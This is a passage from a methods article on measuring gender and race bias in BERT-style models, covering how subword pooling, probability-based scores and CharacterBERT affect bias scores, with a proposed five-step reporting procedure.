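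Sentence vectors also make the choice of template matter more. Delobelle and colleagues drew 20 random sets of ten professions from each of two lists, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female, and measured BERT's gender bias on them with several templates. Neutral templates should have ranked the sets similarly. But when the scores used the vector of BERT's opening marker, many of the correlations between templates were weak, and the one between "There is the [word]" and "The [word] is there" was slightly negative. The scores agreed better when they used the word's own vector.

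### Replacing vectors with probabilities

Kurita and colleagues proposed the log probability bias score, which uses BERT's predictions instead of cosines. BERT learns by filling in blanks, so a researcher can give it a sentence like "___ is a programmer" and read off the probability of "he". Call this $p_{\text{tgt}}$. Replacing "programmer" with a second blank gives $p_{\text{prior}}$, the probability of "he" without that information. The score compares the change for "he" with the change for "she":

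$$\log\frac{p_{\text{tgt}}(\text{he})}{p_{\text{prior}}(\text{he})}-\log\frac{p_{\text{tgt}}(\text{she})}{p_{\text{prior}}(\text{she})}$$

Suppose "programmer" raises the probability of "he" from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers that of "she" from 0.3 to 0.2. The score is then ln(0.6/0.4) − ln(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.81. Dividing by the prior probabilities, 0.4 and 0.3, keeps a general preference for "he" from counting as an association with programming.

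Split words are also a problem for fill-in-the-blank tests. BERT fills each blank with one vocabulary entry, so a split name has no single probability. A researcher could use one blank per piece and multiply the probabilities, but three pieces with a probability of 1% each give one in a million. Hiding one piece at a time greatly overestimates the word's probability, because the visible pieces can make the hidden one easy to guess. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (2023) gives the example of "souvenir", which BERT splits into "so", "##uven" and "##ir". The first piece is easy to guess when the other two are visible. The paper proposes hiding the later pieces of the word as well, or all of its pieces at once. Either way, the researcher still needs a combining rule, now for probabilities instead of vectors.

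Kurita and colleagues replaced the target words with common ones, such as "black" and "white" for the names in the race test. They said many of the original words made the templates ungrammatical and therefore improbable. Husse and Spitz reject this explanation because "This tulip is nice" is as grammatical as "This flower is nice". The replacement can also change the result. In Husse and Spitz's replication with templates, the race score was 0.91 with "black" and "white" but 0.43 with the full lists of names. The illness score was −0.26 with "mental" and "physical" and 0.26 with the full lists.

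When Husse and Spitz used Reddit comments and the full lists, some probabilities were too small for the computer to represent, and five of the eight tests returned no score. One of the five was the career test. Uncased BERT has an entry for every word in that test, so removing split words would not have solved the problem.

It is easier to leave the name in the sentence and have the model predict the attribute, as Nayeem and Rafiei did with adjectives. DisCo, another method in Delobelle and colleagues' survey, gives the model a name followed by "likes to" and a blank, then counts how many of the top predictions differ between genders. The name can have any number of tokens because the method doesn't require extracting its vector or predicting it. Only the predicted words need to be single tokens, and a causal model can do the task if the blank comes last.

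Measuring bias from the model's predictions instead of its word vectors is probably the best way to avoid pooling, but the result isn't a WEAT score and can't be compared with published ones. Splitting words into subword tokens can also still affect the predictions. Delobelle and colleagues recommend using measures that don't rely directly on vectors, such as DisCo or Kurita and colleagues' score, alongside a word-vector test like Tan and Celis's and a test of the model on a practical task.

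### Using a model that doesn't split words

*CharacterBERT* (El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that builds one input vector for each word from its characters. The model looks up a 16-number vector for each character and passes windows of one to seven characters through a set of filters. It keeps each filter's strongest response, then converts the results into a vector of 768 numbers. The layers above are the same as in BERT, so each word also has exactly one contextual vector.

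ELMo builds words the same way, so Husse and Spitz's results already include a model without pooling. ELMo's CEAT score on the intersectional test is 1.03, while BERT's is 0.54 with averaging. But the two models also differ in design and training, so splitting may explain little of the gap in scores.

CharacterBERT allows a fairer comparison because El Boukkouri and colleagues also trained an ordinary BERT on the same text with the same settings. Running an association test on both would show the effect of changing only how words are built. Garí Soler and colleagues compared CharacterBERT with the original BERT, which was trained on partly different text. On a balanced set of split pairs, CharacterBERT was 66% accurate at detecting whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, against 57% for BERT with averaging. But it still gave higher cosines to pairs of different words that BERT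 would split, so removing the tokenizer doesn't remove every difference between rare and common words.

The main drawback of using CharacterBERT is that the results describe a different model. If a company uses BERT to sort job applications, measuring CharacterBERT's associations with "Latisha" doesn't show what BERT associates with the name. CharacterBERT also takes longer to train, about 55 hours compared with 26.5 for the matching BERT on the same hardware.

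Husse and Spitz suggest trying a version of BERT trained by hiding whole words instead of separate pieces. This might improve the vectors of split words, but the model still splits them, so a study using it still needs a pooling rule.

### A procedure for reporting the dependence

A study that keeps its split words can show how much its result depends on pooling by taking these steps:

1. Report the split rate of each of the four word lists, counted in the sentences used for the test. Name the exact version of the model, and explain how the code handles hyphens and phrases.
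2. Choose a main pooling rule and a layer before looking at any bias scores, and give a reason. In a causal model, the last piece is the natural choice, from a layer high enough for the model to have combined the pieces. In a bidirectional model, averaging is reasonable.
3. Check the vectors against human pleasantness ratings, as VAST did, separately for split and single-token words. If the correlation is poor for split words, a score near zero for a list of split names means little.
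4. Compute $d$ with all three rules on the same sentences. Report the range, the difference in cosines behind each value, and whether the sign or the significance changes. The significance test should be two-sided and count each word once, however many sentences it appears in.
5. Repeat the test on the single-token words. The three rules should now agree exactly, which also checks the code. Then draw random subsets of the same size from the full lists to see how much the score changes just because there are fewer words.

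None of the bias studies described above took all five steps, though most of the steps take little extra work. The model needs to process the text only once, since all three rules use the same piece vectors. After that, Husse and Spitz needed about seven and a half minutes on one processor to compute BERT's CEAT score for the flowers test, so two more rules would add about 15 minutes. Puttick and colleagues' software can already run two of the three rules.

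Researchers can also resample the names many times and recompute the difference in measured bias between two pooling rules each time. Both rules use the same names, so this measures the uncertainty of the difference more accurately than comparing two separate standard errors.

BERT's CEAT result on the race test shows how the procedure works:

| Version | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.20 |
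| First piece | 0.22 |
| Last piece | 0.15 |
| Words in BERT's vocabulary, average | −0.17 |

BERT is bidirectional, so averaging is the main rule and its result, 0.20, is the main result. The other rules give results within 0.05 of that, with the same sign. The sign reverses at step 5, but a study that stopped at step 4 could reasonably call the result robust to pooling. With 32 names per list, the main result is also less than one standard error from zero.

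A fair summary would be that the test doesn't establish the direction of the bias, because $d$ is 0.20 with averaging and ranges from 0.15 to 0.22 across pooling rules, but is −0.17 on the reduced lists. Husse and Spitz don't give split rates for each list or a check against pleasantness ratings, so steps 1 and 3 would need new work.

### Does reporting several scores invite selective reading?

One objection to this procedure is that people can quote whichever score suits them, so a company could cite the lowest and a critic the highest. Testing three rules also raises the risk of a false positive. If the rules were independent and each had a 5% risk, the risk of at least one false positive would be 14%. The real figure would be lower because the rules' scores are correlated.

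Researchers who publish only one score can choose the one they prefer, and readers have no way to notice. Fixing the main pooling rule in advance prevents this, and publishing the scores from the other rules shows whether the choice mattered. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) recommends a similar approach to prevent "fairness hacking", the selective reporting of favorable fairness results. It uses multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers list the plausible options for every decision, run every combination and report all the results. Three pooling rules, two kinds of context and two versions of the word lists would give 12 scores. The full set also shows which decision changes the score most.

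Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, similarly advise researchers to justify their choice of bias measure or report many. They reviewed 36 papers on reducing gender bias and found that those testing models on practical tasks usually reported three measures or fewer, typically without explaining why. They also show how much a single score can depend on the makeup of the test data. For a model that predicts people's professions from their biographies, one measure of gender bias, a correlation, changed from 0.71 to −0.89 when they removed test examples so that each profession had equal numbers of men and women.

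Some rules in the range deserve less weight than others. GPT-2's CEAT scores on the intersectional test run from 0.00 with the last piece to 1.17 with the first. In a causal model, though, the vector for the first piece of a name can't contain information about the rest of the name. Without the first-piece rule, the highest score is 0.48. A study should still publish the first-piece score so that others can compare it with earlier work, but should explain why that score deserves less weight.
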